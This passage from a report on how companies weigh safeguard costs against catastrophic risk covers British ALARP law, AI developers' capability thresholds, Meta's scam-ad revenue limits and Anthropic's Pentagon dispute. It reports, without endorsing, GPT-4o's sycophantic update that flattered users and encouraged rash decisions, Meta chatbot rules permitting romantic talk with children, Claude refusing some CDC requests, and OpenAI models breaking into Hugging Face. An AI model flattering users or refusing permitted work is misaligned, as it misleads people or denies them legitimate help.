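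Expert judgment can fill the remaining gaps, but experts disagree a lot, and some misjudge how much they know. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help criminals extort small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. They checked whether experts gave wider ranges of uncertainty when their answers were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a number three times lower than the estimate for criminals without AI, and may have overlooked that estimate. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. Even if the experts had agreed, all nine could have been far from the true value.

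Together, these kinds of evidence can show that a safeguard is failing or that one system is safer than another. They are much less able to show whether a catastrophe has a yearly probability of 0.1% or 1%, and decisions about expensive safeguards often depend on that difference.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means comparing costs with risks but favoring safety when the two are close. Risk specialists say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In its guidance *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, treats the two phrases as interchangeable except in formal legal documents.

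The usual definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Lord Justice Asquith wrote that a mine's owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may leave out the measure only after showing a "gross disproportion" between them. The owner must therefore adopt a safeguard even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk.

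UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views for pipeline operators, turns this into a formula. A company may refuse a measure if

cost ÷ benefit > *DF*,

where *DF* is the disproportion factor. With a factor of 1, this is the ordinary break-even test. The table applies three factors to the $50 million safeguard against a $10 billion loss.

| Estimated cut in yearly probability | Benefit a year | Cost ÷ benefit | Factor of 1 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
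|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $50 million | 1 | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| 0.1 points | $10 million | 5 | May refuse | May refuse | Adopt |
| 0.02 points | $2 million | 25 | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |

The factor gives some protection against a company that underestimates the benefit. If the true cut is 0.5 points but the company estimates 0.1, it will wrongly refuse the safeguard under a factor of 1 and correctly adopt it under a factor of 10. If it estimates 0.02, even a factor of 10 is too small. An estimate 25 times too low would be a bad mistake for an ordinary industrial accident, but competent people could easily disagree by that much about a catastrophe that has never happened.

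Companies also have room to argue about the factor itself. UKOPA's checklist gives values "upwards of 1", depending on the size of the risk and other things. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on when a cost is grossly disproportionate. SHP Online's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that the law doesn't define "reasonably practicable", that the case law is unclear, and that gross disproportion is the test HSE has historically asserted.

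HSE doesn't rely on this test alone. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* also sets limits above which risks are treated as intolerable, which is closer to what supporters of fixed limits want. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that the law prevents the regulator from accepting a less protective option on the grounds that it is significantly cheaper. An AI company under such a rule could replace a classifier with a cheaper one only if the replacement protected people equally well. The same guidance still takes cost into account, recognizing that a measure required in a new plant may be too expensive to add to an old one.

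### Capability thresholds

AI developers can't measure the probability of a catastrophe, so their frontier safety frameworks mostly rely on tests of what a model can do. A developer first describes how a model could contribute to a disaster, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It then identifies the ability the model would need and sets a capability threshold at that level. Staff test new models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards before it releases the model, and in some cases before it continues training.

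By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI says it won't release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

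Thresholds avoid some of the problems with weighing. A company can set one before it knows which model will cross it or how much revenue will depend on that model, and can act on a test result before any harm occurs. In August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported pausing reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

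OpenAI took these steps even though it wrote that the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. It also adopted a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is a false positive. This rule requires staff to show that continuing is safe, whereas NASA's managers had asked engineers to show that flying was unsafe. But the Hugging Face break-in might have led OpenAI to slow down even without a threshold, so the episode is only partial evidence that thresholds work.

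Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed if, among other possibilities, the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections that include classifiers "at least as robust as" its original Constitutional Classifiers. Under this promise, managers may use better engineering to run classifiers with less computing, but they may not save money by making them less robust than the originals.

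Critics object that thresholds show when to act but not how much to do. Murray and colleagues argue that a company that measures only capabilities can't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient. Two models with the same test score can also pose different risks if one is available to anyone and the other only to a few hundred vetted customers.

### Whether competition and cost can move the limit

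Both companies' policies allow competitors' behavior to affect the safeguards they require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, and it must stay more protective than the other developer. That last condition is easier to meet when the other developer is more careless. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, so the clause may change.

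Anthropic gives competition a larger role. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if competitors don't. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the change acknowledges that the old policy gave the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", although Anthropic could always revise it.

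Anthropic's reason is that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research. This is a serious objection to any limit a company imposes on itself, but the same reasoning can leave every company without a limit. Suppose five companies together create all of a risk by offering equally dangerous models, and an attacker needs only one of them. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would barely reduce the risk.

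To guard against this, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, to approve a risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic must also publish the comparison and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic makes a firmer promise for when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment is therefore strongest when a delay would least harm the company's competitive position.

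Anthropic also weighs benefits openly, and each of its risk reports must explain whether benefits to the world justify the risks. When Anthropic relies on a comparison with competitors, the benefits it considers include advancing AI capabilities and its own ability to contribute to safety research. Revenue isn't listed as a benefit, but both of these depend partly on Anthropic's commercial success, so a company that sincerely wants to count only public benefits could still count its own income indirectly.

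A limit that every developer shared would remove the argument from competition. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's leaders want AI companies to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each step up in capability. On the same day, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safety and security measures keep up. The pause shows that a company will sometimes make a large and visible sacrifice without waiting for its competitors.

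### The case for putting numbers on catastrophe

People who prefer numerical estimates accept that the estimates are poor, but argue that a company without an explicit estimate still acts on an implicit one, which nobody can examine or correct. They also think the tools for making estimates are better than critics believe.

One tool is the value of a statistical life, which assigns a dollar value to preventing a death. Economists calculate it from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one death on average. US agencies use roughly that figure when they write safety rules. At $10 million per life, an accident that kills 1,000 people is a $10 billion loss, not counting other damage. The $50 million safeguard breaks even if it prevents five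 deaths a year on average, which may be easier to discuss than a reduction of half a percentage point in the yearly probability of an accident.

The probability of a loss is harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues divide it into parts. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, they calculate

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

If 100 groups make 10 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success causes $500,000 in damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by a fifth, the damage roughly doubles. A filter that held the success rate at 2% while the other three numbers still rose would prevent about a third of the increase.

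The researchers first estimated each number for attackers who made little or no use of AI, using case studies and intelligence about criminals. They then asked how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. Nine experts answered for one kind of attack, discussed their disagreements and answered again. For the other eight kinds, the researchers had language models stand in for the experts. They then sampled repeatedly from the experts' and models' ranges to produce a range for the total damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method.

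Expected damage was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI for seven of the nine kinds of attack, and simple phishing had the largest relative increase. It was higher still for a system that could solve every task on both tests. Expected damage fell for the other two kinds, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large companies. The researchers think AI tools might slow down skilled attackers, but they also found that the language models had given narrower ranges than the original estimates. This lowered the averages, so the method may account for some of the fall.

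The researchers could compare the human experts' predictions with the language models' for ransomware against smaller companies. The experts predicted much larger increases in damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they expect the exercise to be useful because it shows which number people disagree about. Two managers can investigate a disagreement over whether AI doubles the number of attackers, but they may never find out why they disagree if they only argue over whether a risk is "serious".

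This is a good argument for using numbers when attacks are frequent. Criminals attack companies with ransomware every year, so researchers can check some of their estimates against experience. The method is weakest for the rare catastrophes that fixed limits are meant to prevent. Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate average damage, and they acknowledge that experts find it hard to include rare, extreme losses in an average. They also say that their approach can't handle a completely new kind of attack.

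Companies' public reports still describe the risk of rare catastrophes mostly in words rather than numbers. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rates the expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as "low", and calls severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice "very unlikely". If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%, their estimates of the expected loss will differ fiftyfold without either of them realizing it.

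### How much to spend against extinction

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same tools to the worst case, in which AI kills everyone. He starts by valuing a life at $10 million, which implies that each American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than the country's yearly output per person.

Money spent on safety may not work, so Jones multiplies three quantities:

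*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *s* is the share of national output (GDP) to spend each year, and *δ* is the probability of extinction. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and is about 180. With values Jones considers cautious, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so spending should be about 1.8% of GDP.

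The full model gives larger numbers. In its main case, there is a single 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. These results exclude people who are not yet born. If Jones counts one future generation as large as today's population, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

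Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs but zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

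The results show that weighing costs against benefits can favor strong safeguards. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, even without any special concern for the distant future, implies that governments should spend much more to prevent catastrophes in general.

But the inputs are assumptions. Nobody had measured the extinction risk, so Jones drew it from between 0% and 2%, which seemed a cautious range. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, notes the "huge uncertainty" about the model's parameters, though he praises Jones for not abandoning an important problem for lack of data. By Jones's approximation, the best level of spending in the main case is zero if the ten-year risk is below about a third of a percent. People would need about 9,000 years of survival to rule out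 a higher risk from experience alone. Someone who wanted to spend nothing could therefore choose a risk estimate below that threshold, and nobody could show from the record that it was wrong.

Jones also asks how much society should spend, whereas a company decides only its own spending. Jones compares AI developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all slowed down. More accurate estimates wouldn't solve that problem.

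### Whether every limit hides a price

Economists often object that a fixed limit is itself a judgment about costs. A company can promise zero risk only by releasing nothing, so any limit above zero permits some danger, and whoever chose it must have thought a stricter one would cost too much.

The price hidden in a fixed limit is easy to calculate if the risk is known. Suppose a company has promised to keep the yearly probability of a disaster below 0.1%, its new model raises it to 0.15%, and the cheapest way to return to the limit costs $500 million a year. That spending lowers the probability by 0.05 percentage points, so it breaks even only if the disaster would cost at least $1 trillion, or 100,000 lives at $10 million each. If the company thinks the loss would be smaller, the limit makes it overspend, and the money might save more lives elsewhere.

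Capability thresholds involve similar judgments, but express them in words. Someone has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help to a novice and when safeguards "sufficiently" minimize a risk. If a delay would be expensive, staff may be more likely to decide that a model falls just short of a threshold, much as NASA's managers gave the foam strike of October 2002 a lower status than earlier ones and kept the shuttle flying. Outsiders can at least check capability tests, but they can't check a private estimate of the probability.

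The objection is therefore largely correct, but it doesn't make limits pointless. A company that sets a limit in advance judges the cost once, before it knows which product will be late and by how much. If it weighs each case instead, it has to repeat that judgment whenever a safeguard becomes inconvenient, often through managers whose targets depend on the answer. Even a small bias toward the visible cost can add up over many such decisions.

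Despite that advantage, a fixed limit can stay wrong for a long time. The analysis of FDA trials described earlier found the usual 2.5% threshold far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. Weighing would have corrected both errors. The case for a fixed limit is therefore strongest when estimates are very uncertain, the loss is irreversible and the people making the decision profit from a low estimate. It is weak for ordinary false positives, which companies can count and correct.

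A limit also works only if the people it restrains can't easily change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version with a record of what changed. The company can still weaken a limit, but these rules make it harder to do so unnoticed.

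## Whether companies count both sides: internal documents and revenue figures

All four views assume something about what managers know when they decide on a safeguard. A better estimate of the harm might change the minds of managers who see only the cost, but it won't help much if they already have an estimate and weaken the safeguard anyway. Companies rarely publish the internal documents that would show which case is more common, but lawsuits, leaks and a few voluntary accounts have made some of them public.

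### The Ford memo

In 1973, two Ford employees wrote a cost-benefit analysis that became notorious. It compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks in rollover crashes with the value of preventing the deaths and burns those leaks would cause.

| | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
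| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.53 million |
| Cars and light trucks to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The memo listed benefits of $49.5 million and costs of $137 million. The costs were 2.8 times the benefits, so the change failed an ordinary break-even test, although a British regulator applying a disproportion factor of 3 would have required it. The result also depends on the value assigned to a life, and costs and benefits would have been equal at about $690,000 per death. The $10 million that US agencies now use is worth roughly $1.4 million in 1973 prices, so by today's standard the change was well worth making.

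In the version of the story most people know, Ford used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 safety change to each Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* recalls the "tremendous controversy" over this revelation.

The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that this version misstates the memo's purpose. Ford's staff wrote it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The figures covered cars and light trucks from every manufacturer in the American market, not just the Pinto, and did not cover rear-end collisions. The $200,000 per death was the regulator's own figure. Popular accounts also exaggerated the death toll. A columnist at the trade publication WardsAuto repeated the story of exploding Pintos and later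 corrected it, citing Schwartz's count of the deaths.

In the memo, Ford put a dollar figure on harm to other people because it was arguing with a regulator that did the same. The memo therefore doesn't show how Ford chose the Pinto's fuel tank, and it is weaker evidence of what Ford's managers considered when no regulator was going to read the analysis.

### Why a company may avoid writing the harm down

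In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people severely burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. Punitive damages are added to the victims' compensation to punish the defendant. Viscusi writes in *Corporate risk analysis* that this was the largest such award ever in a personal injury case, and that it arose partly because the company had analyzed the risk of fires and the cost of changing the design.

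Viscusi, an economist who studies how people value risks to life, tested whether juries generally react this way. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service considered a car accident. In some versions, the manufacturer had weighed the risk against the cost of a safer design, and in others it had not. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done the analysis. Even a sound analysis, of the kind that government agencies use, did not protect the company.

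A company that put a higher value on life in its analysis also faced a larger penalty. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, in which people start from the company's figure when they have to name an amount of their own.

A jury can punish the more careful of two companies more heavily. Suppose a design change would cost $100 million and prevent eight deaths. One company values each life at $10 million and the other at $1 million, and both reject the change. The first company would have made the change if it prevented more than ten deaths, and the second only if it prevented more than 100. But if a death leads to a lawsuit, jurors are likely to punish the first company more, because its file shows a larger dollar value for each life.

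In later experiments, Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* (2002) found that awards varied with how the company presented its analysis at trial. Model instructions meant to produce economically efficient awards did not help, because mock jurors were unable or unwilling to follow them. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made smaller errors than the jurors in assessing damages and were less inclined to think that a company should eliminate all risk.

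The jurors' reaction may be rational, because a written analysis proves that the company knew about the danger, and many people think that knowingly leaving a danger in place is worse than overlooking it. But every car carries some risk of fire, so every manufacturer leaves some danger in place, whether or not it calculates how much. MacCoun did not find the result surprising after the Pinto controversy. Real jurors hear weeks of argument from both sides, which could make the effect stronger or weaker.

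If company lawyers believe these results, they will advise staff not to put a price on deaths. The lawyers have less reason to worry about a spreadsheet that shows only what a filter costs to run, because it looks like ordinary budgeting. So when a file lists costs but no harm, the managers may never have considered the harm, or they may have discussed it at length and avoided writing it down.

### Meta's estimates of scam advertising

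Reuters obtained internal papers from the finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and reported on them in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles, which contain many estimates of what scam advertising earned Meta and what it might cost the company.

| What staff estimated | Figure | Who gains or loses |
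|---|---|---|
| Ads for scams and banned goods, 2024 | About $16 billion, or 10.1% of revenue | Meta gains |
| Scam ads with "higher legal risk" | $3.5 billion every six months | Meta gains |
| Verifying every advertiser | About $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue | Meta loses |
| Penalties for scam ads | Up to $1 billion | Meta loses |
| Possible liability for users' losses in Europe and Britain | Up to $9.3 billion | Meta loses |
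| Ads with clear signs of fraud | 15 billion shown a day | Users lose |
| Successful US scams that involved Meta's platforms | One third | Users lose |

Meta counted both sides, but it measured its own gains and losses in dollars and the harm to users as a number of ads or a share of scams. Staff did cite an estimate that organized scam compounds cost consumers $63 billion a year, but that figure covers losses worldwide, not only those that began on Meta's platforms.

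Where the documents compare enforcement with harm in dollars, the harm is the penalty Meta might pay. According to a document from November 2024, the $3.5 billion from legally risky scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. The document also records that the company's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, denied that this was company policy. If the document is accurate, Meta reasoned like the company in the earlier example that would pay only a tenth of an accident's cost.

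In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The limit counted honest ads blocked by mistake as well as scams. If the legally risky scam ads were still bringing in $3.5 billion every six months, a team that blocked no honest ads would have reached the limit after removing about 4% of them. Unlike AI developers' capability thresholds, which limit danger, this rule limited the cost of reducing it. Stone told Reuters that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

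The company's threshold for banning advertisers also implies a judgment about the two kinds of error. Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraud, *H* the harm from letting a fraud continue and *F* the harm from banning an honest business. Banning does less harm on average when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

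A threshold of 95% is right only if wrongly banning one business is as bad as leaving 19 frauds running (*F* = 19*H*). The comparison is rough because Meta also used an intermediate option, charging suspected scammers more for their ads. Stone said that in tests of this policy, scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly.

Verifying every advertiser's identity would have been a much larger step, with lost sales of about $7.9 billion a year, or 4.8% of 2024 revenue. Some of that money would have come from scammers, so losing it would have been a cost to Meta but not to society. An economist adding up everyone's gains and losses would leave that loss out or count it as a benefit to the victims. Forgone revenue measures a safeguard's cost to the company, which can be very different from its cost to society when the safeguard stops paying customers from hurting other people.

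Regulators in Taiwan told Meta that it would pay $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits there, and the company verified its advertisers. Meta's tests in places that required verification found that scam ads fell by as much as 29%, but its systems then showed the blocked ads more often in other countries. Staff noted that both the revenue and the harm had moved to those countries, so counting scams in Taiwan alone would overstate the benefit.

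### When Meta measured the benefit and still cut back

Poor measurement doesn't easily explain Meta's record in China. Chinese companies can't advertise on Facebook to people in China, but they spent more than $18 billion in 2024 on ads aimed at people elsewhere. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a dedicated team, which cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024.

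According to the documents, Meta then asked the team to pause after a "follow-up from Zuck", meaning chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. It disbanded the team and for a time let new Chinese ad agencies onto its platforms again. By mid-2025, the share had risen back to about 16%. On 2024 sales, the difference between 9% and 16% is about $1.3 billion a year.

When staff later asked whether Meta would punish large agencies whose accounts carried many banned ads, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team proposed closing only the accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the $28 million in harmful ads found in one month. It first wanted to check that colleagues in charge of ad growth would not object.

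Stone disputed the account of Zuckerberg's role. He said the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. He also said Meta had decided to concentrate on the most serious harms worldwide. If so, managers moved resources to where they would prevent more harm. Checking this would require comparing the harm prevented per dollar in China and elsewhere, and the documents quoted by Reuters do not include that comparison.

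Even so, managers knew the safeguard worked, because they had a measure of banned ads before, during and after the crackdown. As in the children's intensive care unit that lost its successful reforms, a visible benefit wasn't enough to keep the safeguard in place. Meta's crackdown benefited people outside the company, while its cost fell on a sales team with a revenue target.

Meta's earlier choices fit the same pattern. In 2022, it classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because they upset advertisers and public figures. Ordinary users got less attention. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. Meta hoped to reduce that share to 75%.

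After Japanese regulators began searching Meta's public ad library for scams, staff repeated the regulators' likely searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. They called this managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. Stone replied that ads removed this way disappear from Meta's platforms as well as from the library, so the work did prevent some harm. But it also made the library a worse measure of how common scams were, because fraudulent ads that regulators were unlikely to search for could stay up.

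Reuters found similar pressure over Meta's chatbots, which are open to users aged 13 and over. An internal rulebook of more than 200 pages, approved by legal, policy and engineering staff, had allowed the bots to have romantic conversations with children. Two people familiar with internal meetings said Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on the meetings. It said the passages about children were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and it removed them after Reuters asked about them.

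### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and sometimes encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update passed review because good numbers outweighed a warning that nobody had quantified.

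Before releasing a new version of a model, OpenAI runs automated tests that score its skills and behavior, and safety tests that focus mainly on direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Finally, in an A/B test, a small group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups' ratings and use of the product.

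For this update, the automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify this as sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company chose to release the update based on the favorable data, despite a few testers' unease, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call."

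OpenAI had used users' approval both to help train the model and to decide whether it was ready. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the subject, the company promised to change its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy.

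An A/B test is good at detecting small changes in what most users like, but poor at detecting rare, serious harm. Suppose the update would seriously harm one user in 20,000. A test with 50,000 users would include two or three such people, and they might have given the model a thumbs-up. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, 25,000 would be seriously harmed.

The testers were in a similar position to the engineer who warned about *Challenger* without data to quantify the danger. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the people who had used the model. But a company can't cancel a release every time a tester feels uneasy. To know how much weight such doubts deserve, OpenAI would have to record them for every release and see how often they turned out to be right.

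OpenAI corrected this mistake quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is proxy measurements or testers' impressions. The harm was unusually easy to see because anyone could notice the flattery. A subtler change with the same test results might have stayed in place much longer.

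### What Anthropic said its limits would cost

Anthropic has publicly estimated how much revenue it could lose in its dispute with the Pentagon over its rules against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It later asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

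Anthropic sued on March 9. Three of its executives estimated the damage from the Pentagon blacklisting in court filings, which The Standard summarized in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

| Revenue at risk | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million |
| 2026 revenue tied solely to work for the department | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
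| Expected yearly revenue from the whole public sector | More than $500 million |
| Revenue from defense contractors and others dependent on the department | 50% to 100% of it |
| 2026 revenue across the whole company | Multiple billions of dollars |

The executives also said that a partner working for the Food and Drug Administration had switched to a rival model, which removed more than $100 million in expected revenue. They said that negotiations worth about $180 million in total with financial institutions had run into trouble, and that one financial technology customer had cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million.

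These figures mostly measure the cost of the government's reaction, not of the two restrictions. If the department had simply chosen another supplier, Anthropic would have lost the agreement, worth at most $100 million a year on average, and whatever further business might have followed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the department switch, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But on February 24, Hegseth threatened the designation if Anthropic did not give way within three days, and Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. By then, it had reason to include the risk of this larger loss in the expected cost of its limits.

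Anthropic also had a reason to give high estimates, because it was asking the judge for urgent protection from serious harm. The judge blocked the government's measures on March 26, so later results can't show whether the estimates were right. The company wrote its share prospectus for investors, and Mowshowitz thinks it plays down Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety. The court filings alone could easily give the opposite impression.

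A company can estimate a loss before it happens, as Anthropic did within ten days of the government's order. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, adjusted the company-wide figure for how likely each customer was to read the order broadly. Finance staff could calculate this expected loss because they had contracts, customer names and prices to start from.

Anthropic used words, not a dollar figure, to describe the harm its limits were meant to prevent. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A dollar figure would have been hard to defend, since much of the harm would be to privacy and political freedom. Anthropic also couldn't have estimated one from experience. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the company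 has no direct view of how the department uses its model and no technical means of enforcing the limits. Anthropic might therefore never have found out if the restrictions had stopped a dangerous use.

The same case shows how an ordinary false positive can hurt a company. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. The government's lawyers still brought up the refusals repeatedly in their case against the company.

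### Sales that Anthropic chose not to make

The cost of other limits is harder to estimate. Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. It could add up what these customers had been paying, but AI sales were growing so fast that past bills are a poor guide to what they would have spent a year later. Some might have moved to Chinese models anyway.

In April 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Glasswing and promised to cover the first $100 million of their costs. Fortune (2026) reported early estimates that Anthropic could charge these participants about five times as much for Mythos as for Opus, its previous model. At such prices, keeping Mythos from other customers could have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue.

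A skeptic quoted by Fortune thought Anthropic probably lacked the computing power to offer the model widely. If so, the delay cost much less than it seemed to. Suppose a company's processors earn $100 million a week running its existing models. Half of them might earn $70 million running a new model instead of the current $50 million, so waiting a week costs $20 million, not $70 million. If the new model needs so much computing power that it would also earn only $50 million on those processors, waiting costs nothing, and the company can still take credit for caution. Safety and a shortage of processors can both be real reasons for a delay, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered without knowing how much spare capacity the company had.

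### Whether leaked and litigated papers are typical

Stone said that the documents Reuters obtained "present a selective view" of how Meta deals with fraud. Every leak is selective to some degree, since someone chooses what to pass on and reporters choose what to print. A memo in which managers approve an expensive safeguard without argument is unlikely to make the news. Documents from lawsuits have a similar bias, because most lawsuits follow an injury or a dispute. Researchers who relied only on these sources would greatly overestimate how often companies put money before safety.

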